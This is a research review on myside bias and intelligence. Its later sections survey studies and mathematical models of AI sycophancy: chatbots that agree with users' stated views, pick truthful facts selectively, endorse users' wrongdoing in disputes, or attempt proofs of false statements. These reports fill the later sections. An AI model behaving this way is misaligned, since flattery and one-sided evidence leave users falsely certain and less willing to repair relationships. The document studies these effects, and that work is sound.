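*Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (Stanovich, West and Toplak, 2013) reviewed research with many kinds of task and concluded that the size of myside bias has very little to do with intelligence. In one series of experiments, people criticised flawed studies whose conclusions agreed or disagreed with their opinions. Those with higher verbal ability reasoned better about both kinds of study. People were generally harsher about studies that disagreed with their opinions, and the size of this difference did not depend on verbal ability.

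Another experiment avoided party politics. Some students read that a German car was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash, and 78 per cent of them thought the United States should ban it. Other students read the same statistic about the Ford Explorer, for which it was true, and only 51 per cent of them thought Germany should ban it. Students above the median for intelligence were as partial to the American car as those below it.

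The review also covers an experiment much like Perkins's, in which students wrote arguments for and against making students pay the full cost of university. They gave more arguments for their own side, but the more intelligent students' lists were no more lopsided than other students'. This conflicts with Perkins's result, perhaps because the instructions differed. Perkins asked people to write down their thoughts, whereas these students had to argue both sides.

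Most participants in these studies were university students, who differ less in intelligence than the general population. That makes any relationship between intelligence and bias harder to detect. Stanovich and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that several of the correlations were zero rather than small.

Stanovich and colleagues also describe an exception, which involves arguments like this one: all things that are smoked are good for the health; cigarettes are smoked; therefore cigarettes are good for the health. The conclusion is false, but it follows logically from the premises. When asked to assume that the premises are true and judge only the logic, more intelligent people are better at ignoring what they know about cigarettes. Stanovich and colleagues infer that intelligence helps people set a belief aside once something has alerted them to the need.

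But Taber and Lodge repeatedly asked their students to be fair, and the knowledgeable ones were still biased. The difference may be that "assume the premises are true" is a definite procedure that a capable person can follow. Someone told to be fair must first notice where they are being unfair, and according to Kunda, people with a directional goal generally don't notice this.

### Reflection and false news

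The main support for the view that ability reduces bias comes from research on false news by the psychologists Gordon Pennycook and David Rand. *When Does an Individual Accept Misinformation?* describes the design of one of their studies, which 763 people completed in 2017. Participants took a seven-question test of cognitive reflection and rated the accuracy of 30 headlines, half of them false. Ten headlines favoured Republicans, ten favoured Democrats and ten were neutral.

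In this and several later studies, more reflective people were better at telling true headlines from false ones. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that reflection mainly helps partisans fool themselves, but it doesn't show that reflection reduces bias, for the reason given with the invented table. *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure* reports as separate findings that reflection predicts better discernment and that people judge headlines that suit their politics to be more accurate. A reflective person could reject more false headlines on both sides and still give their own side the same advantage.

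Very few researchers have tested whether that advantage changes with reflection. *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach* could cite only one headline study that tested whether partisan bias grows with reflection, and that study found no evidence that it does.

### When different beliefs look like different motives

Most of the evidence for magnification has a problem that larger samples wouldn't solve. Tappin and colleagues point out that people's political identities are correlated with their more specific beliefs and with the information they have come across before. When an experimenter changes evidence so that it conflicts with someone's politics, the change usually also makes the evidence less plausible given what that person already thinks, so a perfectly impartial reasoner with the same beliefs would treat it differently too.

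For example, suppose the analyst at the transport ministry is 80 per cent confident that congestion charges reduce traffic, and a colleague is only 20 per cent confident. Neither has a preference about which answer is right. They read a new study reporting that charges don't work. Before seeing the result, both thought there was a 50 per cent chance that the study was sound. If it is sound, it had a 90 per cent chance of reaching the right answer, and if not, its result is no better than a coin toss.

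How likely is it that a sound study would report that charges don't work? For the analyst, the probability is (0.8 × 0.1) + (0.2 × 0.9) = 0.26. For her colleague, it is (0.2 × 0.1) + (0.8 × 0.9) = 0.74. A worthless study would report this half the time. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the study is sound, now that they have seen its result:

- analyst: (0.5 × 0.26) ÷ (0.5 × 0.26 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 34 per cent
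- colleague: (0.5 × 0.74) ÷ (0.5 × 0.74 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 60 per cent

The analyst now thinks the study is probably worthless, and her colleague thinks it is probably sound. Their ratings of it would look just like those of Taber and Lodge's students. Yet neither has ignored the evidence. Under the same assumptions, the analyst's confidence in congestion charges should fall from 80 to 63 per cent, and her colleague's from 20 to about 10.

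People can criticise a study and still learn from it. Tappin and colleagues describe an experiment, published by Kunda in 1987, in which women who drank a lot of coffee read research linking heavy coffee drinking to a disease in women. These women rated the research more harshly than other participants did, but they also became substantially more worried about getting the disease.

If intelligent people know more about politics, their beliefs may match their party's more closely. Intelligent people on opposite sides would then start further apart and disagree more about the same evidence, even if their reasoning were no more motivated. This might explain Kahan's result with the reflection test. A liberal who already thinks climate sceptics are unreflective has some reason to doubt a test on which sceptics do better.

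Tappin and colleagues therefore measured what people believed before and after they received new information. They asked 501 Americans how likely each of 16 political statements was to be true. Half of the statements favoured Democrats and half favoured Republicans. After each answer, participants saw the word TRUE or FALSE, which they knew was right two times out of three. Later they rated the statements again. A signal of TRUE should double the odds, so someone who started at 60 per cent (odds of 3 to 2) should end at 75 per cent (3 to 1).

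People who scored higher on cognitive reflection ended up closer to the correct figure, although this was clear on only one of the researchers' two measures of distance. They also responded more than unreflective people to politically welcome signals and less to unwelcome ones, a statistically significant difference. That gap alone would count as magnified political bias, but the least reflective people had moved too far on unwelcome signals and not far enough on welcome ones, which is the reverse of political bias. The most reflective people were close to the right answer on both. Tappin and colleagues reached the same conclusion in a second study, which measured how informative participants thought the signals were.

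The experiment is good evidence that reflective people don't simply refuse to learn unwelcome facts. It is weaker evidence about how they respond to arguments, because the word FALSE gave participants no reasoning to criticize, whereas Taber and Lodge's students had whole paragraphs. Tappin and colleagues acknowledge this difference, and they had to simplify the information to calculate what people should believe.

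In *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, Glüer-Pagin and Spectre (2024) raise a different objection, which would apply even if numerate people did show a wider gap. They reconstruct Kahan's proposed mechanism and conclude that it involves motivation to reason but no motivated reasoning. On Kahan's explanation, numerate people whose first impression of the gun-ban table is politically unwelcome look again, reason soundly and find the right answer. Those who like their first impression hardly reason at all.

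Kahan could reply that deciding when to stop is part of reasoning, and that someone who checks only the answers they dislike is steering towards a conclusion. That seems right on the broad definition used here. The habit would do the same damage whether or not it counts as motivated reasoning, because a person who checks only unwelcome results will catch the errors that hurt their side and miss the ones that help it.

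### New data from Europe

The largest recent test avoids two weaknesses of the earlier work, which relied on Americans and used party loyalty as a proxy for people's opinions. Cefala, Kartal and colleagues (2026), in *Sorting fact from fiction when reasoning is motivated*, surveyed 3,682 people in Austria, Germany and the United Kingdom in 2023, using samples that closely matched each country's population. They analysed responses from the 3,227 people who took between ten minutes and two hours to complete the survey.

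Participants answered 16 questions about the news, most of them on immigration, climate change, inequality or science, and gave their opinions on each subject. One question was whether more than 20 per cent of the UK population is Muslim, according to the latest census. The answer is no, so the question was discordant for opponents of immigration and congruent for its supporters. The researchers measured ability with a 12-item test of fluid intelligence and a five-point scale of education.

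People got only half of the quiz answers right on average. They were 18 percentage points more accurate when the right answer suited their opinions (congruent questions) than when it conflicted with them (discordant questions). Each extra point on the intelligence test raised accuracy by 1.1 percentage points on discordant questions and 1.2 on congruent ones. Each extra level of education raised it by 1.6 and 1.7 points, respectively. So more intelligent and more educated people did better on both kinds of question, but the gap stayed about the same. These estimates imply that someone at the top of both scales would do about as well on discordant questions as someone at the bottom would on congruent ones.

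A direct test of whether the gap varied with intelligence had the same result. The gap grew by an estimated 0.1 percentage points for each point on the intelligence test, with a standard error of 0.2. Even at the upper end of the margin of error, someone with a perfect score would have a gap only about 6 percentage points wider than someone who scored zero. Education may have narrowed the gap slightly, but that result was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

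The results for individual topics were less consistent. The next table shows how many percentage points each measure of ability added to the gap. An asterisk marks results that were significant at the 5 per cent level.

| | Per point of intelligence (0–12) | Per level of education (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Science | +0.7 | +4.1* |
| Climate change | +0.7 | −0.9 |
| Immigration | +0.4 | −4.5* |
| Inequality | −1.4* | −0.3 |

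More education was associated with a much wider gap on science and a much narrower one on immigration, and the two roughly cancel out. Three of the eight results were significant, which is more than would be expected by chance, so ability probably matters on some subjects. But the direction of the effect isn't consistent, and the researchers had not predicted this pattern.

Cefala and colleagues found that people with higher cognitive ability held stronger opinions about science, which here means public health and subjects that attract conspiracy theories, such as 5G and water fluoridation. They suggest that attitudes to science are part of these people's identity. *Cognitive ability, but not cognitive reflection, predicts expressing greater political animosity* reports a related result about feelings towards political opponents. Both results hint that more able people sometimes have more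 at stake.

The quiz's design could produce the same pattern without any motive. The researchers balanced the questions so that the right answer contradicted mainstream expert opinion half the time. An educated person who trusts health authorities will get many of those questions wrong, even if trusting them is an excellent policy outside the quiz. Cefala and colleagues acknowledge that they can't determine from their model whether a preference or a prior belief is responsible. Their "motivated reasoning" is myside bias in this report's terms.

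People could also retake the quiz with a hint for each question. The hints were right three times out of four. When a hint contradicted their first answer, people changed it only 31 per cent of the time. They were 3.6 percentage points more likely to change it if the hint favoured their own opinion. On science questions, this difference grew with intelligence, by 1.5 percentage points for each additional point on the test.

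The researchers report that, among people who showed this kind of bias, the difference grew with intelligence on all four topics. But they left out everyone who had leaned the other way. More intelligent people changed more of their answers in general, so they had more room for large differences in either direction, and removing one direction could make them look more biased than they were. When the researchers included everyone, they found no significant effect across the topics as a whole.

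Borghi, Tappin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind over bias*, collected 4,963 ratings of news messages from 504 people in the United Kingdom. Participants favoured congruent messages on political and non-political topics alike. The researchers had planned in advance to test whether two traits changed this. One was cognitive reflection, and the other was inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an automatic response. (For the second, their dataset, *Cognitive Control and Motivated Reasoning* (2024), lists a go/no-go task, in which people respond to one signal and have to stop themselves responding to another.)

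Any relationship between bias and either reflection or inhibitory control was probably small. On political topics, greater reflection was more likely to go with less bias than with more, the opposite of what Kahan's view predicts. The results for inhibitory control were inconclusive.

### A verdict on the first premise

The strong version of premise 1 is probably false as a general claim about able people. The best estimate of ability's effect on political bias is close to zero and rests on large samples from several countries. The evidence that ability magnifies bias comes mostly from small samples, from tests of political knowledge, or from experiments that couldn't separate motives from prior beliefs. Some caution is needed because the researchers overlap. Ben Tappin worked on the large American study of numeracy by Stagnaro and colleagues, on *Bayesian or biased?* and on *Mind over bias*.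 But Cefala and colleagues, a separate group using a different method, also found no overall effect.

The claim that ability reduces bias is not much better supported. Reflective people are more accurate, and they may be slightly less biased on political topics, but nobody has shown a large reduction, so able people are also mistaken if they assume that intelligence protects them from bias.

Perkins's results give some support to the weaker version of the premise, that intelligent people can supply more arguments for their own side, which is the version that matters most for assistants. His results and the later ones would fit together if intelligent people are simply better at producing whatever arguments they set out to produce. They defend their own view when left to themselves, but can argue both sides when asked. If this is right, we can learn little from the analyst's intelligence about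 whether ten arguments for the congestion charge will mislead her, and more from whether she usually asks for ten against it.

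## How one-sided answers can entrench a belief, even in a perfect reasoner

The analyst at the transport ministry may ask only for arguments in favour of the congestion charge because she wants it to succeed, or she may have no such wish and simply have the charge on her mind. Two mathematical models from February 2026 suggest that she could end up overconfident in either case.

Both models describe the same chain of events. A user phrases a question around a view she favours, the assistant replies with evidence that matches it, and she treats that evidence as a fair sample of what exists. Her confidence can rise this way even if nobody lies and she does every calculation correctly. Researchers have measured the links in this chain in practice and found some much weaker than others.

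### Questions that lean towards an answer

The best evidence on how people phrase their questions comes from internet searches. Leung and Urminsky (2025) report 21 studies with 9,906 participants in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*. In one study, 768 people rated their beliefs about six topics, including caffeine, crime and nuclear energy, and wrote down what they would type into Google to learn more. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis then rated which way each search term leaned. For example, "caffeine health risks" and "caffeine health benefits" lean in opposite directions.

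Most terms were neutral. The share that leaned one way ranged from 9 per cent for crime to 34 per cent for the economic effects of coronavirus. People's terms tended to lean towards what they already believed, but the correlations were only 0.13 to 0.24. The correlation rose to 0.34 when people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8 per cent of that group said they had picked their term to confirm a belief, and the pattern remained when the researchers left them out. The true figure may be higher, since people often don't notice when they are aiming for a particular conclusion.

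The search results had a larger effect. Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned people to search for, say, "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". The two groups' opinions of nuclear energy then differed by 1.39 standard deviations, a very large gap for one search. The smallest gap on any topic was 0.29, for crime. To check whether the wording of the search term influenced people by itself, the researchers ran a version in which everyone saw the same results but believed they came from different searches, and the gap disappeared.

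Chatbot answers had a similar effect, even though they acknowledged the opposing view. When 774 people read ChatGPT's answers to leaning questions, the gaps on petrol prices, crime and nuclear energy were each about half a standard deviation.

How much of a belief's persistence comes from the person's own choice of words? In another study, 751 people rated their beliefs about caffeine, searched, and rated their beliefs again. Half used their own search term and half used "caffeine health benefits and risks". Among people who used their own term, each extra point of prior belief went with 0.64 points of belief afterwards. Among those who used the broad term, the figure was 0.55. So broad results loosened the hold of prior beliefs, but only slightly. (Some persistence is reasonable, of course, because one page of search results shouldn't erase everything a person knows.)

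Leung and Urminsky also tried broadening the answers without telling participants. They had 793 people ask a chatbot how age affects mental abilities. They instructed one version to give the most relevant answer and the other to give a balanced answer with several perspectives. People who got the balanced version ended up with a more favourable view of ageing, and they found its answers just as useful and relevant. The researchers did not measure whether the new beliefs were more accurate.

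Leaving the correction to users worked less well. Letting people run a second search themselves did not weaken the link between their prior and final beliefs, though that study had only 130 participants. Asking people beforehand to imagine how the opposite search term might have affected them roughly halved the gap between those who searched for caffeine's benefits and those who searched for its risks.

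### How closely assistants follow the user

Someone with an opinion can ask an assistant to support it, or can just state it and ask a question. Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026) tested the two separately in *Confirming Our Biases?*. They gave six models 160 prompts on ten topics, from abortion to the angles of a triangle. Each prompt began with an opinion, such as "I personally believe that World War II was a justified conflict", and ended with a yes-or-no question. Half of the prompts also told the model to focus on evidence either for or against the user's view. The researchers paired every opinion with its opposite, so a model unaffected by the user's wording would agree with the user half the time.

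When explicitly asked to favour one side, the models did so between 59 per cent of the time (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 84 per cent (Gemini 3 Pro). When the prompt only revealed an opinion, they agreed with it between 47 and 57 per cent of the time, and only two of the six, Qwen 2.5 and GPT-5 Nano, did so significantly more often than chance. All six are older than today's leading models, but giving three of them more time to reason made little difference.

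The analyst can discount advocacy that she has asked for, but these prompts also asked whether the opinion was true, and the requested direction influenced that answer too. Even on the angles of a triangle, the models followed the request 75 per cent of the time. Some drew on the geometry of curved surfaces, where the angles don't add up to 180 degrees. If the analyst asks for the case for the charge and then asks in the same message whether the charge is a good idea, she shouldn't treat the second answer as an independent opinion. (The percentages combine requests for support with requests for a challenge, so she could also use the models' compliance to get a critic.)

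Merely stating a preference affects a model's answer more when the question has no factually correct answer. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models, including several released in the autumn of 2026, about 20 personal decisions with two defensible options each, such as what to name a cat. Compared with a neutral question, "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?" raised agreement by an average of 24 percentage points, with increases in 105 of the 106 models.

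Many newer models agreed less often when the user wrote "Luna is the better choice, right?", but the same models agreed with the plain statement. Nearly all models agreed more when the question ended in "maybe?" than in "right?". Parikh concludes that the newer models are reacting to a particular wording rather than discounting leading questions in general. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that sycophancy rises as users move from asking a question to making a statement and then to expressing conviction.

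Questions with a definite answer offer only partial protection. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, put about 42,000 factual questions to 14 openly available models. The most damaging phrasing, which presented a wrong answer as shared between the user and the model ("We think the answer is X"), cut accuracy from 57 to 28 per cent. Larger models resisted wrong opinions better than smaller ones.

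Seo and colleagues also varied whether the user claimed to be an expert, and accuracy changed by no more than two percentage points. This bears on the amplification claim because these models did not defer more to users who sounded knowledgeable, at least on simple factual questions.

An assistant can follow a user's framing even if it has no tendency to please. In *FramingQA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave nine models legal, medical and financial cases to classify. With a neutral multiple-choice question, the models were right 55 to 62 per cent of the time. When the question named the right category, accuracy rose to between 70 and 90 per cent. Naming a wrong category lowered accuracy in seven of the nine models, usually by much less than naming the right one raised it. Kim and colleagues attribute the effect to models reasoning from an assumption in the question, as a helpful colleague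 might. If so, training assistants to flatter less would not fully remove the effect.

### Why a fair-minded user gains confidence and learns nothing

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, by Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths, models a user who updates her beliefs perfectly but assumes that the assistant's examples are a fair sample, when the assistant has in fact selected them to match what she says.

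To illustrate their argument, suppose a hundred analysts are each 70 per cent confident that congestion charges work. If charges work, traffic falls in 60 per cent of the cities that introduce one. If they don't, it still falls in 40 per cent, for other reasons. Each analyst tells an assistant what she thinks and gets one city as an example. In the model, the probability that someone states a view equals her confidence in it, so 70 analysts say that charges work and 30 say that they don't.

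A fair assistant ignores what the analysts say and picks a city at random. A sycophantic assistant picks a city as though the user were right, so it gives a success story 60 per cent of the time to the 70 analysts who say charges work, and 40 per cent of the time to the other 30. Overall, 54 per cent of the analysts hear about a success.

Analysts hear about a success 54 per cent of the time, which is how often someone who is 70 per cent confident would expect to: (0.7 × 0.6) + (0.3 × 0.4) = 0.54. By Bayes' rule, those who hear about a success become 78 per cent confident, and those who hear about a failure drop to 61 per cent, so the average is still 70 per cent. With a fair assistant, the average would have moved slightly towards the truth, to 71 per cent if charges work and 68 per cent if they don't, and it would have kept moving with every further example.

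The general proof takes one line. Write *h* for a hypothesis and *d* for an example. Then, adding up over all possible examples,

average new belief in *h* = Σ [p(*d* | *h*) × p(*h*) ÷ p(*d*)] × p(*d*) = p(*h*)

The part in square brackets is Bayes' rule, and the p(*d*) inside it is how often the user expects to see that example. The p(*d*) outside is how often the assistant supplies it. A sycophantic assistant makes the two equal, so they cancel, leaving the belief the user started with.

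The group has learned nothing, but its members think they have. An analyst who says that charges work and keeps asking for examples on that basis will typically have heard about 60 successes and 40 failures after a hundred cities. Each success multiplies her odds by 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5 and each failure divides them by 1.5, so the 20 extra successes multiply her odds by about 3,300. She is now more than 99.9 per cent confident that charges work, and she would be just as confident if they did nothing.

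Batista and Griffiths stress that this user has no confirmation bias and no motive. Her only mistake is a false assumption about where the examples come from.

### An experiment with number sequences

To test the idea, Batista and Griffiths recruited 557 people online to play a game based on a classic psychology experiment. Players had to work out the rule behind sequences of three numbers, starting with 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers had to be even, but many people first guess something narrower, such as "goes up by two each time". In each of three rounds, players stated a guess, rated how likely it was to be right and received another sequence from a chatbot built on GPT-5.1.

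All players saw sequences that obeyed the true rule, but the chatbots chose them in different ways. If a player guessed "goes up by two", a chatbot instructed to confirm the guess might offer 8-10-12, while one told to disconfirm it might offer 2-8-14. A third chatbot took sequences from a random list, and a fourth had no instructions about what to choose.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Players who found the rule | Change in confidence (points out of 100) |
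|---|---|---|
| At random | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To disconfirm the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default behaviour | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who used the default chatbot did about as badly as those whose chatbot was set up to confirm their guesses, and they grew more confident. Among people shown random sequences, five times as many found the rule. Most of that group still failed, but they rightly lost confidence in their wrong answers.

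A fifth chatbot had instructions to make players feel intelligent and correct, but none about which sequences to choose. Of its users, 11.8 per cent found the rule, which is no worse than with the default chatbot. So the choice of examples probably did more harm than the praise.

In the random group, 16.1 per cent of people gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8 per cent in the confirming group. People who feel lost may be more likely to quit, which would make the random group look more successful than it was. But the difference in the groups' results is too large for dropout to explain. If 16.1 per cent of the random group also gave no final guess, and none of them would have found the rule, the group's success rate would still have been about 25 per cent. If everyone without a final rating had kept their original confidence, the group's average confidence would still have fallen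 by about 48 points.

A more serious limitation is that nobody played without a chatbot. In the original version of the game, from 1960, people chose their own sequences to test, and they overwhelmingly chose ones that fitted their guess. Players might therefore have done no better on their own than with the default chatbot. The experiment shows that one-sided selection by an assistant is worse than random selection, but it doesn't test premise 2 of the amplification claim. Number sequences are also very different from the opinions and decisions that other researchers have studied.

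### How an assistant can mislead with the truth

The second model was motivated by real cases in which people became convinced of outlandish things during long conversations with chatbots, such as that they had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues asked whether this could happen to someone who reasons perfectly.

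The user in the paper's model wants to know whether a claim is true and starts out 50 per cent confident that it is. In every round she voices an opinion, choosing each side with a probability equal to her current confidence in it. The chatbot privately looks up two relevant facts and tells her one of them, and she updates her belief. Each fact has a 3/5 chance of pointing towards the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing the wrong way.

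A fact that supports the false side therefore multiplies the odds of that side by 3/5 ÷ 2/5 = 1.5, and a fact against it divides them by 1.5. If she starts from even odds, 12 more supporting facts than opposing ones bring the odds to 1.5 to the twelfth power, or about 130 to 1, which is just over 99 per cent confidence. Chandra and colleagues treat 99 per cent as the point where a person might act dangerously on a false belief, and 11 more supporting facts would leave her just short of it.

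An impartial chatbot picks one of its two facts at random, so 40 per cent of its replies support the false side. She may get several misleading replies in a row, but on average the replies lead her towards the truth. Her chance of ever becoming 99 per cent confident in the falsehood is less than 1 per cent.

Now suppose the chatbot never lies but always picks whichever of its two facts better suits the opinion she has just stated. If she states the false belief, the chatbot can support it unless both facts point towards the truth, which happens with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. So it supports her 64 per cent of the time instead of 40 per cent. If she keeps stating the false belief, every hundred replies will contain, on average, 28 more that support it than oppose it, and her confidence in it will typically pass 99 per cent after about 43 replies.

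Most users in the model don't keep voicing the false belief. They start undecided, so they sometimes voice the true one, and the chatbot then supports that instead. The model's probabilities imply that about 15 per cent of users eventually become 99 per cent confident in the falsehood if a truthful chatbot flatters them in every reply. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated conversations of 100 rounds at each level of flattery and found that false certainty became significantly more common even when a truthful chatbot flattered in only a tenth of its replies. False certainty was more common still with a chatbot that could also make things up, reaching half of users when it flattered in every reply.

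Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate from earlier tests that AI assistants flatter users in 50 to 70 per cent of replies. Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in only 9 per cent of conversations where people asked its assistant, Claude, for personal guidance, according to an extract that the software developer Simon Willison published on his blog in May 2026. But Anthropic's classifier checked for behaviour such as excessive praise and giving in when challenged, so it may well have missed replies that were polite and accurate but selective.

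The gap between these estimates matters because the rate of flattery determines whether a conversation tends to lead the user towards the truth or away from it. If she keeps voicing a false belief to a truthful chatbot, the share of replies that support it is 40 per cent plus 24 points times the rate of flattery. That share exceeds 50 per cent only if the chatbot flatters in more than about 42 per cent of its replies. Below that rate, the conversation still leads her towards the truth on average, though more slowly and with a greater chance of going wrong than if the chatbot never flattered. At 50 to 70 per cent, it would usually lead her away from the truth.

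In one respect, the model may understate how much assistants can entrench a belief, because its chatbot only chooses which facts to mention. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), which examined real conversations of this kind, reports that chatbots sometimes dismissed counter-evidence that users brought up.

### Users who know about the flattery

The user in both models is a perfect reasoner only in a limited sense. She calculates flawlessly, but it never occurs to her that the replies keep agreeing with whatever she has just said, though an intelligent person might well notice this.

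Chandra and colleagues therefore changed their model so that the user suspects the chatbot of sycophancy. She knows how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies, but not how often this one chooses them that way. After each reply, she updates both her belief about the claim and her estimate of the chatbot's sycophancy. If the replies match her opinions too closely, she starts to discount them.

This made false certainty much rarer at every level of flattery, though still more common than with an impartial chatbot. With a chatbot that could lie, the risk remained significantly raised when between 10 and 50 per cent of replies were flattering. Above that, the user quickly noticed the flattery and stopped trusting the chatbot. A chatbot that told only the truth was harder to detect, and it misled informed users more often than the lying one did. Chandra and colleagues suggest that selective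 truths leave less statistical evidence of flattery than inventions do.

However, the remaining risk has to be small if the user's assumptions are sound. If she starts at 50 per cent and has an accurate idea of how common flattery is, then when she reaches 99 per cent confidence she should be wrong no more than one time in a hundred. So when a claim is false, she can reach 99 per cent confidence in it in at most about one conversation in 99, averaged over the kinds of chatbot she might meet. Chandra and colleagues reply that even a tiny increase affects many people when a billion use chatbots. That is a good reason for developers to care, but the model gives an informed, careful individual little cause for alarm.

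Real people may make less use of the warning than the simulated user does. Chandra and colleagues describe two men who kept spiralling even though their chat transcripts show they had come to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy. They also cite experiments in which some people who noticed the flattery became sceptical, while others accepted it or even liked it.

### What this means for able users, and what a motive adds

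Entrenchment doesn't require a motive, and intelligence alone doesn't prevent it. In both models, the user reasons better than any human, yet she can still become certain of something false. To avoid this, she needs to know how the assistant selected its evidence, and she can't work that out from the evidence alone if she never suspects a problem.

But neither model shows that able people fare worse than others, because neither includes a variable for ability. The models are compatible with an able user being quicker to suspect the assistant, but also with her trusting her own reading of the evidence too much to question the assistant.

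A motive would strengthen several steps in this process. Someone who wants the congestion charge to succeed is presumably more likely to ask outright for supporting evidence, and in the tests by Adas and colleagues an outright request influenced models far more than a stated opinion did. She is also less likely to voice doubts. In the model by Chandra and colleagues, voicing doubts keeps most users from becoming confident in a false view, because a flattering chatbot will support a doubt as readily as a belief. A user who always voices the same false view to a truthful chatbot that always flatters will almost certainly become more than 99 per cent confident in it eventually.

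A motive can also affect how she treats the replies. Suppose that charges don't work and the assistant is impartial, so that 40 per cent of its replies support her and 60 per cent count against her. If she finds a reason to dismiss more than a third of the unwelcome replies, fewer than 40 per cent of all replies still count against her, and she drifts towards the false belief without any flattery. A balanced assistant might therefore help motivated users less. Leung and Urminsky expect broader results to help less on politically polarised topics, where people resist changing their minds.

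*What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted self-diagnosis, draws on an older review by the psychologist Raymond Nickerson to list four conditions that strengthen confirmation bias: a firm commitment to the initial belief, ambiguous evidence, a source that seems credible, and a personal motive. All four could easily be present when someone reads an assistant's answer about congestion charges. Only the last is a motive, and the other three are common enough among people who sincerely want to know the answer.

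### Conclusions that someone can check

In both models, everything the user learns comes through the assistant. People can often get information elsewhere, and a good independent check can undo much of the effect of flattery. Suppose 12 supporting replies have brought a user to odds of 130 to 1 in favour of a false claim. She then runs a test that is right 99 per cent of the time, and it contradicts the claim. This divides her odds by 99, leaving her about 57 per cent confident. A second independent test would probably settle the question.

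Mathematics offers the clearest case, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in a suitable formal language. Assistants can be sycophantic about mathematics too. The web article *It agrees because you pushed back* describes BrokenMath, a benchmark from October 2025 in which GPT-5, when given false statements, tried to prove them in 29 per cent of cases. The resulting arguments might fool a user who only read them, but a proof checker would reject them, however fluent they were and however much the user wanted the theorem to be true. The checker only confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement as written, so the user still has to make sure that the statement means what she thinks it means.

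The analyst has nothing comparable. She could compare traffic before and after a city introduced a charge, but other things will also have changed, and she would have to choose which cities to compare. Many questions people bring to assistants are even harder to check. Willison quotes figures from Anthropic that show sycophantic behaviour in 25 per cent of guidance conversations about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality.

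## What happens to people's beliefs and decisions after talking to an agreeable assistant

In the mathematical models, users always updated their beliefs according to the formula. Real people skim, argue back and sometimes remember that chatbots flatter everyone, and an assistant may tell them something useful while flattering them. The second premise of the amplification claim is that assistants entrench beliefs. To test it, researchers have to let people talk to an assistant and measure what they believe afterwards.

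Three large projects have studied how talking to an agreeable assistant affects people's political opinions, personal quarrels and economic decisions. Their main results seem to conflict. Two report that agreeable assistants made people more extreme or more convinced that they were in the right, while the third reports that an agreeable assistant drew people back from their initial leanings. Much of the conflict arises because the projects compared the agreeable assistant with different things.

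### Political opinions

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, report three experiments with 3,285 people. In the first, which Hedrih (2026) describes in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and how certain they were of their view, had a short conversation with a chatbot built on GPT-4o, and gave both ratings again. The researchers divided them into four groups:

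- One group talked about gun control with a chatbot that had no special instructions.
- A second talked to one with instructions to validate and affirm their perspective.
- A third talked to one with instructions to question their beliefs and open them up to other views.
- The fourth talked about owning cats and dogs.

The pet conversations make this a fair test of premise 2 because people spent time with a chatbot without discussing gun control.

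Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that the agreeable chatbot made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised their certainty by 4.04 points. The disagreeable one made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group. These shifts are small, but each followed a single brief conversation. The chatbot without special instructions did not make attitudes significantly more extreme, which surprised the researchers.

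The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and changed the topics to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. Across the project, agreeable chatbots made people more extreme and more certain in their views, and disagreeable chatbots made them less so.

After talking to an agreeable chatbot, people were also more inclined to rate themselves as better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. This is clearer evidence of unjustified confidence than the political results are, because a short chat about immigration doesn't make anyone more intelligent. A chatbot that argues for stricter immigration rules, however, may supply some real evidence for them, so a little extra certainty could be reasonable.

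### Personal quarrels

Most people know more about their own arguments with friends and relatives than about the evidence on gun control. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when people discuss these arguments with an assistant.

They first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or was planning to do. On average, the models did so 49 per cent more often than people did. The prompts included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where users describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. In all 2,000 cases the forum had decided that they had, but the models sided with the user 51 per cent of the time. The models also endorsed 47 per cent of actions from a list of harmful ones, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. (That figure leaves out replies that took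 no clear side.)

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four disputes from the forum, then read a reply that either affirmed their behaviour or agreed with the forum's verdict. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The next table shows how much an affirming reply changed people's answers compared with a critical one, in points on a seven-point scale.

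| | Participants | Feeling "in the right" | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real dispute, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest for real disputes, perhaps because people already had firm views about them, but they were still substantial. People felt about 25 per cent more in the right and were about 10 per cent less willing to make amends. In messages to the other person, three quarters of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with half of those who had received affirmation.

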